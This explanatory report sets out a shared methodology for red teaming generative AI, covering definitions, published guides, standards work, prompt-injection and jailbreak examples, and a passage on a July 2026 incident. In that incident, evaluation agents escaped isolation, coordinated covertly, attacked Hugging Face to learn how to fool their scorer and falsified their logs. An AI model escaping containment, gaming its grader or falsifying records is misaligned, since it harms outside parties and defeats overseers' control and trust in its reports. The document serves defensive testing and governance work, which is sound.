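# A shared methodology for red teaming generative AI: what developers, operators, governance staff and regulators need from it

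## What is generative AI red teaming, and why do people mean different things by it?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a very large body of existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Red teaming is a structured attempt to find ways it fails, made from the point of view of an adversary or of someone it might harm. For example, testers might try to make the software reveal a stranger's address or explain how to make a poison. They record what they tried and how the software responded.

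Beyond that common ground, people may use the term for very different activities. Anthropic has used it for more than 150 hours of sessions with biosecurity experts. Google DeepMind has used it for a procedure in which one language model wrote roughly half a million test questions for another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described both in its short paper *What is Red Teaming?* and complained there of a "lack of clarity" about the term.

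### Models, systems, agents and two kinds of attack

Suppose a travel company gives its customers a chat assistant. The assistant is built on a model, a trained network that takes in text and computes a reply. The company probably rents access to the model from a developer rather than training its own. It adds standing instructions ("help customers with their bookings"), its refund policy, a link to the bookings database and some filters. The model and these additions together form the system, and customers interact only with the system as a whole. If the company then lets the assistant decide for itself which steps a changed itinerary needs, such as cancelling one flight, buying another and refunding the difference, the system becomes an agent.

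The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a prompt as any input that an AI system processes to generate an output. An example is "Can I move my Friday flight to Sunday?" A guardrail is a control that keeps the system within its intended limits, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing another passenger's passport number.

A jailbreak is a request phrased or altered so that the model answers what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for forging a visa stamp might ask for a chapter of a novel in which a forger teaches an apprentice, and get a chapter that contains working instructions. Prompt injection is text in the system's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a fraudulent hotel sends a confirmation e-mail with hidden white-on-white text that tells any assistant reading it to forward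 the guest's itinerary to an outside address. When the guest asks for a summary of the e-mail, the assistant forwards the itinerary. The user is the attacker in the jailbreak example and the victim in this one.

Even these two terms have no fixed definitions. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), a handbook from a software-security non-profit, describes prompt injection as tricking the model into breaking its rules or leaking sensitive information. The forger's novel would also count as prompt injection under that description.

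### The four groups who use the results

Developers train the model or build the system around it. They have to decide which failures to repair and whether to do so before release. The operator is the organisation that runs the system for its users, which in the example is the travel company. It decides whether to switch the assistant on, for which tasks, and with access to which data and tools.

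Governance staff are the people in risk, legal, compliance, audit and board roles who can approve, restrict or stop a system's use. They seldom run tests, but they must judge whether the organisation is willing to accept the risk that remains after repairs. Regulators are public bodies that set or enforce legal duties for AI systems. They must decide whether a company has met those duties and whether to demand more evidence or intervene.

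The groups overlap, since one firm can be both developer and operator, and both kinds of firm employ governance staff. Still, all four may be told "we red-teamed the assistant", and each has to base a different decision on that statement.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from a tabletop war game. The Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, with independent evaluators playing the attacker against classified systems and identifying weaknesses that needed repair.

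After the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers a different kind of red teaming, in which they challenged the assumptions in their own side's plans. So before anyone applied the term to a chatbot, red teaming could mean either attacking a working system or challenging a plan.

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chat assistants) dates the AI practice to 2023, which is slightly late because Anthropic had already published an exercise with paid crowdworkers in 2022. But the term did reach the public in 2023. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming event.

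### Four definitions side by side

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ..." (Federal Register, 2023). Under this definition, testers often work with the developers and under controlled conditions, and the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. The new administration had revoked the order by late January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but the working definition that Majumdar and colleagues give in 2025 still follows it almost phrase by phrase.

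OWASP's definition is broader and more specific about method. It describes a structured methodology that combines human expertise with automation to find gaps in safety, security, trust and performance. NVIDIA, a chip company that also releases its own models, defines red teaming as systematic testing for vulnerabilities and behaviours that endanger the systems that run or use a model. It divides this testing into a security branch and a content branch. The Frontier Model Forum defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure.

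| Definition | Which failures count | What the testers examine | What they produce | What the exercise is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (Federal Register) | Any flaw, including discrimination and misuse | An "AI system", in a very broad sense | Flaws, plus a duty to report a model's "performance" | Safe deployment; information for the government |
| OWASP | Safety, security, trust and performance gaps | The model and every connected layer | Findings, judged against statistical thresholds | Meeting internal aims and outside requirements |
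| NVIDIA | Security failures and content failures, as separate jobs | Models, and systems that contain them | Individual failures, where one is enough | Exploration that informs release decisions |
| Frontier Model Forum | Harmful capabilities, outputs, infrastructural threats | The full system, including data and infrastructure | Examples that later feed measurement | Early discovery, repeated after each repair |

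The international standards bodies also appear to think the vocabulary needs work. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification on red teaming, 42119-7, whose scope begins with definitions and terminology and covers all types of AI system (ISO/IEC, 2025).

### Where the definitions part company

The oldest disagreement is over whether red teaming is a security activity. Computer security specialists usually use the term to mean emulating an attack on an organisation's defences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that the 2023 definition was not limited to security and did not strictly require adversarial methods, so it could include penetration testing, automated scanning and much else. The Center worried that people would treat one kind of test as a substitute for another.

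Another worry was whether US law, which gives some protection to people who probe software for security holes in good faith, also protected people who probe a chatbot for bias. NVIDIA's remedy is to specify the type of red teaming every time, which seems sensible and adds only one word. Security red teaming covers attacks on properties such as confidentiality and requires people with a security background. Content-based red teaming covers outputs that break the model's stated or implied rules of behaviour, and requires lawyers, ethicists or other domain experts to judge how serious a finding is.

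A second disagreement is over whether red teaming tests a model or a system, and the executive order was inconsistent on this point. It defined red teaming as testing for flaws in an AI system, but it required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report how the model performed in red-team testing.

Microsoft's experience is fairly direct evidence that testing a system can reveal risks that testing the model alone misses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 specialists first probed OpenAI's raw GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's safeguards. Later, more than 50 people tested Bing Chat, the search assistant Microsoft had built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the safeguards in place. They started with a list of known risks from the first exercise and still found new ones. Microsoft published no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the second exercise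 added.

Organizations also disagree about whether red teaming should quantify security. NVIDIA says that this is not the goal, and treats a single failure as a finding because it shows that the failure is possible. OWASP notes that a generative system may answer the same request differently each time, and concludes that testers need statistical thresholds to tell a successful attack from ordinary variation. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different reports. NVIDIA's approach produces a transcript, while OWASP's may produce an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that someone judged to have worked under stated conditions.

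According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on such rates, automation also blurs the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, in which an evaluator scores a model on a set of test questions. NVIDIA lists "manual" among the defining characteristics of red teaming, yet its free tool garak, which has "red-teaming" in its full name, automatically checks a model for more than 120 categories of weakness.

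The last disagreement, about purpose, is probably the most damaging. NVIDIA's account, which draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners, describes red teamers as seeking out limits, following hunches and prizing novelty. Such a search can find failures nobody had imagined, but it has no natural end point. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, concedes that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation but infers from existing practice that the main aim is coverage, a comprehensive view of the harms a system might do.

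OWASP goes further, claiming in its executive summary that red teaming *ensures* systems will remain secure, ethical and aligned with an organisation's goals, which no test could do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA takes a more modest view in Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, which treats red teaming as one part of a wider process of safety and security evaluation.

### Security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of this inconsistency. It reviews six publicly known exercises (on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Claude, and several models at DEF CON) and 104 research papers, and finds no agreed practice.

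Some organisations ran a single round of red teaming, while others continued for months. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to provoke, which left the harder ones untested. Two of the expert exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour, although Anthropic published a full set of 38,961 attacks. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

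The research papers were no more uniform. Of the 104, 69 covered only what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, where people disagree about what counts as harm, as with hate speech. Another 19 covered only consentive risks, such as leaks of private data, which they consider unacceptable in any context. They conclude from this that researchers have put too much effort into dissentive risks. The categories are a bit too neat to support that conclusion. For example, the survey lists phishing e-mails among the things a model should never write, but companies often commission fake ones to train their staff.

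Feffer and colleagues argue that using the term "red teaming" as an answer to every regulatory concern verges on security theatre, a display of precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. They say this because a company can satisfy the public definition with almost any test and need not report what it found or fixed. They do not call red teaming useless, and they note that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

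Their evidence consists of public disclosures, as they acknowledge, so it shows more about what companies were willing to publish than about what they did internally. NVIDIA, for example, reports that it postpones a release when a model falls short in pre-release tests. But the criticism holds for governance officers and regulators, who usually see only what a company discloses. It also had support within the industry, where even firms with red-teaming experience wanted a clearer definition when the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments. To remedy this, the paper proposes a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, beginning with which version of which artefact the team is testing.

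The variety remained two years later. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions to testers differed along thirteen dimensions. One team's instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while another's named a risk area and listed its subcategories.

The same paper includes an experiment on whether this matters. The researchers ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, keeping the attacking model and attack method fixed while using 45 versions of the instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The choice of harm to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model to test.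 Because the attacks were automated, the result may not carry over exactly to human teams.

### Has the practice become too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice of red teaming has become too narrow, whereas the 2024 survey found that the term covered too many activities. They say red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole undertaking, but in generative AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. They want red teams to ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure under real conditions.

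They propose work at two levels. Micro-level red teaming tests the model for the limits of what it can do, odd cases that expose unexpected behaviour, and risks that might surface after release. Macro-level red teaming follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, and during maintenance whether anyone would notice the system slowly getting worse. A flaw in the model should prompt a fresh look at the system, and knowledge of how people use the system should guide what the testers try on the model. A further "meta" level deals with risks that arise only from interaction, such as between several agents or between an agent and its users.

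The history that Majumdar and colleagues give weakens their appeal to an original intent. In their account, the Prussian officers, the RAND analysts and the NSA's evaluators were all simulating an opponent, and the American school for challenging assumptions came later. If red teaming includes asking whether a project should exist and how to destroy its data at the end, it also becomes hard to distinguish from general risk management, and readers learn even less than before from the claim "we red-teamed it". Majumdar and colleagues admit that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer cleanly to systems with probabilistic behaviour, and they report no trial of their scheme.

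The distinction between levels is still worth keeping, because a report that states whether a test was macro or micro lets an operator see whether anyone examined the whole product or only the model inside it. Security testers already work with this kind of structure. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) contrasts their staged engagements and structured reports with generative AI red teaming, which remains fragmented.

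### How the differences mislead people

In the travel company example, the developer's security team tests the assistant for prompt injection and data theft, fixes what it finds, and reports that the red team has no open findings. The company's compliance officer assumes the tests also covered unfair treatment of customers and approves the launch. But nobody has checked whether the assistant gives worse advice to passengers who write in broken English, because the security team didn't consider that part of red teaming.

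The company's IT department, as operator, relies on a different document, the developer's red-team report on the underlying model. The report is accurate, but the developer tested the model alone in a chat window, and the company has since connected it to customers' mailboxes and the refund tool. A hidden instruction in an e-mail could now trigger a payment. The developer's testers couldn't check for this because their setup included neither e-mail nor a refund tool.

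Suppose a regulator asks a company how safe its assistant is, and the company replies that 20 of 2,000 red-team prompts made it fail. The regulator takes this to mean that one customer in a hundred will have trouble. But the testers wrote those prompts because they expected them to cause trouble, and kept the successful ones so that the developer could fix the failures. They were not trying to estimate how often an ordinary customer would encounter one.

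Some months later, the company's governance staff send the regulator a second report, on an outside team's two weeks of testing, which found nothing serious. Both the staff and the regulator treat this as evidence that the assistant is fit for use. The outside team had understood its job as open exploration. It spent most of the two weeks on the refund tool, because its first few attempts there looked promising, and it tested only in English.

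## What steps does a shared methodology contain?

The misunderstandings at the travel company arose because each reader had to guess what the testers had done and which version of the assistant they had tested. A shared methodology puts the work in a fixed order and requires a written record at each step, so that people who were not there can check the work.

Published guides divide the work into very different numbers of steps. A 2024 guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, has 15, while Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British regulator for online safety, has four. The order is much the same, though, and is easiest to follow through a single exercise. Suppose the travel company wants to connect its assistant to the refund tool and decides to test it first.

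### The decision, the scope and the team

The exercise begins when someone with authority over the launch orders it. This step produces a mandate, perhaps a page long, that states why the company is testing now, who pays, and who may delay the launch because of the result. Governance staff are its main readers. Ofcom advises firms to reserve the option of abandoning a roll-out if a model turns out to be too vulnerable. Putting that option in writing is more useful before the results come in, when nobody is yet committed to a launch date. Tests do sometimes change a release. For example, OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

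The mandate also needs a budget. According to Ofcom, no firm publishes the full cost of an exercise, but some figures are public. OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, so their fees would total between $50,000 and $200,000. Google's exercises typically last six weeks to three months. A travel company would spend far less, and Ofcom thinks most small firms can afford a version that is still useful.

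The next step is to write a scope statement. It lists the version of the assistant the team will test, the instructions, filters, data and tools that version will have, the languages the tests will cover, and what the team won't test. All four groups should read it. If the company's IT department had seen one for the developer's earlier test, it would have noticed that the developer had tested a model with no mailbox attached.

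Ofcom distinguishes open-ended exercises, which look for any kind of harm, from targeted ones, which focus on an area already identified by a risk assessment, user complaints or the law. The scope statement should specify which kind of exercise is planned, because finding nothing means something different in each case.

OWASP's 2025 guide lists four areas to test: model, implementation, system and runtime. For the travel assistant, the model is the rented network on its own. The implementation includes the company's standing instructions and filters, and the system includes the bookings database, the mailbox connection and the refund tool. Runtime is what happens when real customers use all of this together over weeks.

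The third document lists the team's members, their skills, and their ties to the developer or the company. Governance staff read it to judge the team's independence, and a regulator may want it later for the same reason. Ofcom describes teams that mix generalists such as software testers, specialists in the harm under study, and engineers who can automate part of the work.

AI expertise may not be the most important skill for a red teamer. Snap, the social media company, paid outside hackers for each way they found past the safety filters on its image features. The hackers started from about a hundred descriptions of forbidden pictures, and a member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the successful ones knew little about AI. Knowledge of a language or a community can matter more. ActiveFence, a safety company, had specialists write over 20,000 prompts in seven languages. Its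 Bengali prompts used the phrasing of a particular nationalist movement, which a translated list of prompts would probably have missed.

### What the host and the red team promise each other

The next step is to agree on rules of engagement, a document long used in computer security. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should adopt it. Before the work starts, the red team and the host, the organisation whose system the team will attack, agree on scope, threat model, permitted methods and legal terms. They also set red lines to prevent accidental damage and decide who will learn of any findings and when.

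The host and the red team both have obligations. The host specifies what it wants from the exercise, including any reports or demonstrations that would help it make repairs. It gives testers who act in good faith reasonable legal protection and allows them to publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. The red team uses its experience to help set the rules, then follows them and puts the host's goals first.

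The host and the red team also decide who will run coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure in which the finder of a flaw privately warns everyone affected and agrees with them on a publication date. If the host runs it, the host keeps the red team informed, and the red team follows up if it hears nothing.

Sinha and colleagues give an example of what happens without such coordination. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same weakness.

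Because the travel company rents its model, it can permit attacks on its own system, but the developer's usage policy governs attacks on the model. Such policies often give good-faith researchers no protection, so the developer needs to sign the agreement too. Even then, no agreement can set aside criminal law. Ofcom pointed out in 2024 that possessing or making sexual images of children is a crime in the UK, so a firm could not directly test whether its model would produce them.

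Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a stage of agreement and preparation before the attacks, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported attacking an AI component. The gap is striking, but research papers are weak evidence of commercial practice, because an academic who attacks a model downloaded to a laptop has no host to sign an agreement with.

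Some researchers object to any borrowing from cybersecurity because they think AI differs in kind from other software and an old structure would stifle a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest path, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. This argument is convincing where there is an attacker, but less so for the passenger who gets worse advice for writing in broken English, since nobody is attacking that passenger. Rules that require the team to put the host's goals first could also leave out such passengers if the host didn't think of them. Perhaps a domain expert or a consumer representative should comment on the rules before anyone signs them.

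### From threat model to attack scenario

Once the agreement is in place, the team writes its threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what they might harm and why, and what access and knowledge they would have. For the travel company, one entry might describe a fraudster who can email a customer but cannot log in to anything. Another might describe a customer who wants a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Developers and the operator's security staff check that the people described are realistic.

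Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams are particularly weak at this step. Some teams attack only the model when there is an easier way to get the same result, or work hard to extract information that a web search would provide. Sinha and colleagues recommend building profiles of likely attackers from actual intelligence and usage records, and updating them often.

A threat model that covers only attackers would leave out ordinary use, which is one of three common types of scenario that Ofcom found. In this type, testers enter innocent prompts and watch for harmful answers, such as the claim in Google's search summaries that eating rocks could be healthy. The other two types are deliberate misuse and attempts to get round safety filters.

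The team then writes two easily confused kinds of scenario. A risk scenario describes a harm in business terms, such as "the company pays a refund to someone not entitled to it." An attack scenario lists the steps a tester will take to try to cause that harm. In this case, the tester plants an instruction in an e-mail to an invented customer, asks the assistant to summarise the customer's inbox, and checks whether the refund tool receives an order.

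Governance staff and the operator read the risk scenarios, and can point out a missing one without knowing anything about prompts. The attack scenarios go to the testers and developers, and should probably go no further until the weaknesses are fixed, since they describe how to attack the system. One risk scenario usually needs several attack scenarios, because one failed attack does little to rule out the harm. Ofcom notes that models often withstand a single technique but fail against a combination.

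### The test environment and its stop rules

The company now builds a test environment that it can attack safely. It copies the assistant, fills a bookings database with invented passengers, and replaces the refund tool with one that records each refund without issuing it. The environment record lists these substitutions and every other difference from the live service. Developers need this record to reproduce failures, and operators need it to see which results may not carry over to the live service, since a controlled setting never fully reproduces real use.

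Stop rules accompany the environment record. They specify which events halt the exercise, who can halt it, and who can restart it. For the travel company, the events might be a real payment, the appearance of a real passenger's data, or any traffic to an address outside the test. The operator's on-call staff must have these rules before the first attack.

This step is much more important for agents than for systems that only write text, where it can seem like a routine chore. An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 made this clear.

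### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations in which AI agents with reduced safeguards tried to break into practice targets. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that they also reached other outsiders' environments, including that of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

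The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

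This was a test of the models' capabilities, not a red-team exercise on a product. But a red team creates the same hazard when it gives an agent tools and tells it to attack something, and several details of the incident are directly relevant to preparing a test.

OpenAI intended the environment to be isolated, but the agents showed that it was not. An environment record should therefore state who tried to get out before the exercise began, how hard they tried, and what happened. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake, so checking that each task has a solution is part of containment as well as good measurement.

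Agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Teams that test agents therefore need to keep their logs somewhere the agents cannot write to.

The events of June 27 are the best argument for written stop rules. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. People on call see many alerts that come to nothing, so the right decision is harder to see at the time than in hindsight. If a rule had said that any unplanned contact between isolated agents halts the run until a named person restarts it, the staff would not have had to decide on the spot.

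Hugging Face had not agreed to any rules of engagement. Such rules bind only the host and the red team, but a test that escapes can harm people who never signed them. The agreement should therefore also state who will warn outsiders and how quickly.

METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information, though METR says the text notes any removal important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so what outsiders know about the June alert comes from the company.

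OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups its remedies under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI also promised to review how it works with outside testers. The review is to cover how the parties agree on scope, how OpenAI assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and its expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification. Anyone drafting rules of engagement for a test of agents could use these topics as a checklist.

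The travel company does not need defences on this scale to test a chat assistant with a dummy refund tool. It would need more of them if the assistant could write and run its own code during the test.

### Attacks, logs and urgent reports

During the attacks, the team logs the time, the tester, the assistant's version, the exact input, the full output and any tool calls for each attempt. The log includes failed attempts because they are needed to work out how many tries a success took. Developers are the main readers, and a regulator may ask for extracts.

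People and automated tools are good at different parts of this work. A human tester who notices that requests beginning "tell me a story about" work better than others can explore that opening further. A language model can write far more prompts than a person can, and Ofcom cites research in which machine-written prompts compared well with human ones in variety and complexity.

The log should record which was which. If the subject is distressing, the log should also record when testers took breaks or passed material to a colleague. Sinha and colleagues recommend recovery services for people who test for psychological and social harms.

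Some findings cannot wait for the final report. If a tester discovers on the second day that the live assistant shares the weakness and already has access to real mailboxes, the team sends an urgent notice to the operator and the developer. The notice needs only to describe the failure, list the affected systems and suggest a way to limit the damage until the weakness is fixed, such as disconnecting the mailboxes. Depending on the law, the operator may have to pass the notice on to a regulator. Japan's guide includes confirming this escalation route among the preparations, which is sensible because the team may need it early in the exercise.

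### Analysis, report, repairs and retest

After the attacks, the team decides which attempts succeeded. Ofcom found that evaluators often calculate an attack success rate and break it down by type of harm and technique. Some label each output safe or unsafe. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale whose categories include refusals ("direct safe"), replies that are harmless only because the model failed to recognise the request ("indirect safe"), and nonsense. It counts "indirect safe" replies separately because a model that misses the danger in a question today may answer it once it becomes more capable.

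The analysis produces a list of findings, each with its evidence. The developer and the operator should see the list in draft, because they may know that an apparent failure came from a quirk of the test environment. They should not be able to delete a finding merely because they dislike it, so any disagreement goes into the text.

The final report goes to all four groups, usually in more than one version. It includes a statement of what the team tested, how deeply, and what it left untested. Sinha and colleagues describe a division of labour from cybersecurity in which the red team demonstrates a weakness and argues fairly for its severity, and the host works with the team on the remedy.

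Many exercises go wrong at the repair stage. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it hard to add safeguards, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch. One expert thought a firm was less likely to act on a failure that appeared only after 20 or more exchanges, since ordinary users rarely go that far. That is reasonable for a passenger asking about luggage, but not for a fraudster seeking a refund, who is willing to keep trying for much longer.

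Firms can retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or widen the next round of tests. But many AI weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating the model as fallible and putting layers of protection around it. The travel company cannot guarantee that its assistant will ignore every hidden instruction, but it can require staff to approve refunds above a small amount. The repair plan lists each finding with an owner and a date, or with the name of the person who accepted the risk. Governance staff read the plan most closely because they sign it.

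Finally, the team repeats the attacks. Replaying the original prompts can only show that the developer has blocked those prompts, so the team tries new variations as well. It also checks that the repair has not broken legitimate refunds. Governance staff use the retest record to close or reopen the finding, and the operator uses it to check whether the version now in service is the one that passed.

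### How the published processes compare

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on October 20, is the most recent published process and has eight phases. The international standard on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, is still a working draft. It has three phases, and its official scope covers planning, execution, and documentation and reporting. The scope also calls for alignment "as appropriate" with ISO/IEC 29119, the international software testing series. Part 2 of that series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, describes the processes of an ordinary software test, and the table shows which of them correspond to the red-teaming phases.

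| Process | Before the attacks | The attacks | After the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, official scope | Planning | Execution | Documentation and reporting |
| Nearest processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 | Test planning | Test design, environment set-up and execution | Incident reporting and test completion |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, 15 steps | Steps 1–5: launch, resources, plan, environment, escalation route | Steps 6–10: risk scenarios, attack scenarios, attacks, records, winding up | Steps 11–15: analysis, draft report, final report, improvements, follow-up |
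| OWASP manual, eight phases | Planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping | Exploitation, persistence | Impact assessment, reporting, remediation |
| OWASP 2025 guide, four test areas | Choice of model, implementation, system or runtime | Separate tests for each area | Findings for each area |
| Ofcom, four steps | Planning, including scenarios | Running the evaluation | Analysing the results; acting on them |

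Many of the differences are only in the names. OWASP's "remediation", Japan's improvement steps and Ofcom's "acting on the results" all mean fixing the problems found. "Exploitation" is what the other guides call running or conducting the attacks. The number of steps also means little, since Ofcom puts the team, objectives and scenarios in its first step, while Japan's guide spreads the same work over several.

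A few differences do change what gets tested. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's manual, describes its phases in some detail, based on the July draft, which may differ from the final version. In the persistence phase, testers check whether a successful attack can outlast a single conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. Ofcom's process has no equivalent, so a team that follows it could report every successful attack on the travel assistant without discovering that one of them still affects the next customer.

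Another difference is reconnaissance, in which testers gather intelligence about the target, for instance by inferring which family of models it uses from the way it refuses requests. This makes sense for a team imitating an outsider. A team with access to the developer's documents could skip this phase and would probably find more weaknesses in the same time, but it would learn less about what an outsider could do. The report has to state which kind of team did the testing.

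Ofcom includes ordinary use. OWASP's manual covers safety as well as security, but its sequence of reconnaissance, exploitation and persistence doesn't naturally suggest ordinary use. Japan's guide stands out for separating risk scenarios from attack scenarios, which gives governance staff something they can read and correct before testing starts.

The processes also end at different points. An ordinary software test ends when the testers hand over their results. The process in Japan's guide continues until someone has followed up on the improvements. The July draft of OWASP's manual went a little further, according to NeuralTrust, by turning each successful attack into an automatic test that runs whenever the software changes, and into a rule for the people who monitor the live system. So a company that claims to have "completed" a red-team exercise may have stopped at the report or carried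 on to the retest, depending on the guide it used.

OWASP's four areas fit the table awkwardly because they divide up what is being tested and are not steps. A team can apply every step to any one of the areas.

### The standards still to come

ISO/IEC 42119-7 cannot settle these differences yet because its official stage is 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026. A joint group of the ISO/IEC committees on AI and on software engineering is responsible for the standard. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI, a South Korean research institute, proposed the standard and is editing it.

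As of mid-2026, the drafters had not settled whether red teaming should only find failures or also measure how often they occur, or whether it should test the model, the system or both. NVIDIA and OWASP already disagree on the first question. The answers especially affect the early steps. A team that only needs to find failures can follow its hunches and keep whatever works, but one that also has to measure them must decide before the first attack how it will choose prompts and who will judge the replies, because it cannot reconstruct those choices afterwards. If testing the model alone satisfies the standard, the travel company could have a compliant report that never mentions the refund tool.

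A second project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, came from Singapore and covers systems that take text prompts and return text. It is also at stage 20.00, and a working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. The project was up for consideration at the committee's plenary meeting in Singapore in April 2026. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes that ISO standards usually take several years of review and voting.

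BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* reproduces the text of the proposal, which is narrower than its title suggests. The proposal limits red teaming to safety testing with prompts. It excludes wider security testing and attacks such as poisoning the training data, which the July draft of OWASP's manual included. It treats benchmarking as a separate, complementary method.

The proposal is meant to make results easier to compare, but it rules out specific quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. One firm could therefore follow the standard with 50 prompts and another with 5,000. The proposal also builds on 42119-7, so any delay to that document may delay the proposal too.

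One part of the series, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), is already available. It applies the 29119 software-testing standards to AI systems and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. It is a general overview and, according to the proposal for 42119-8, lacks specific guidance for generative text systems.

Some governments have not waited for a shared methodology. South Korea issued its own guideline on operating AI red teams in July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). For now, a team that wants people elsewhere to understand its work can name the guide it followed and the steps it left out. It should also answer the drafters' two open questions in its scope statement.

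## How can one finding be recorded so that all four groups recognise it?

If a team names the guide it followed, readers can see how the team worked. They also need to recognise what the team found, which is harder because each profession has its own name for the same failure.

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a store of documents before answering and gives the model whatever looks relevant. The store holds the bank's help pages, letters that customers upload, and a summary of every customer's account.

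A tester plays a fraudster with an ordinary account and uploads a letter containing a line of white text on a white background. The hidden text instructs the assistant to look up another customer by name and quote the balance. The tester then asks for a summary of the letter. In 7 of 200 attempts, the reply includes the other customer's balance. In another 200 attempts, the tester types the same instruction directly into the chat, and the assistant refuses every time.

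The developer would probably file this as prompt injection. The bank's IT department, as operator, would see an access-control fault, because the assistant could read accounts its user had no right to see. The compliance officer would call it a disclosure of personal data, and a regulator might count it as one customer's loss of privacy. All four are right, but unless something links their files, the bank may fix one problem and leave the other three open, or report one failure as four.

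### Microsoft's ontology

Microsoft's AI red team has published the structure it uses to describe failures. It calls the structure an ontology, meaning a fixed set of things that a description must mention and the relations between them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain its five parts:

- The system is the model or complete application under test.
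- The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user.
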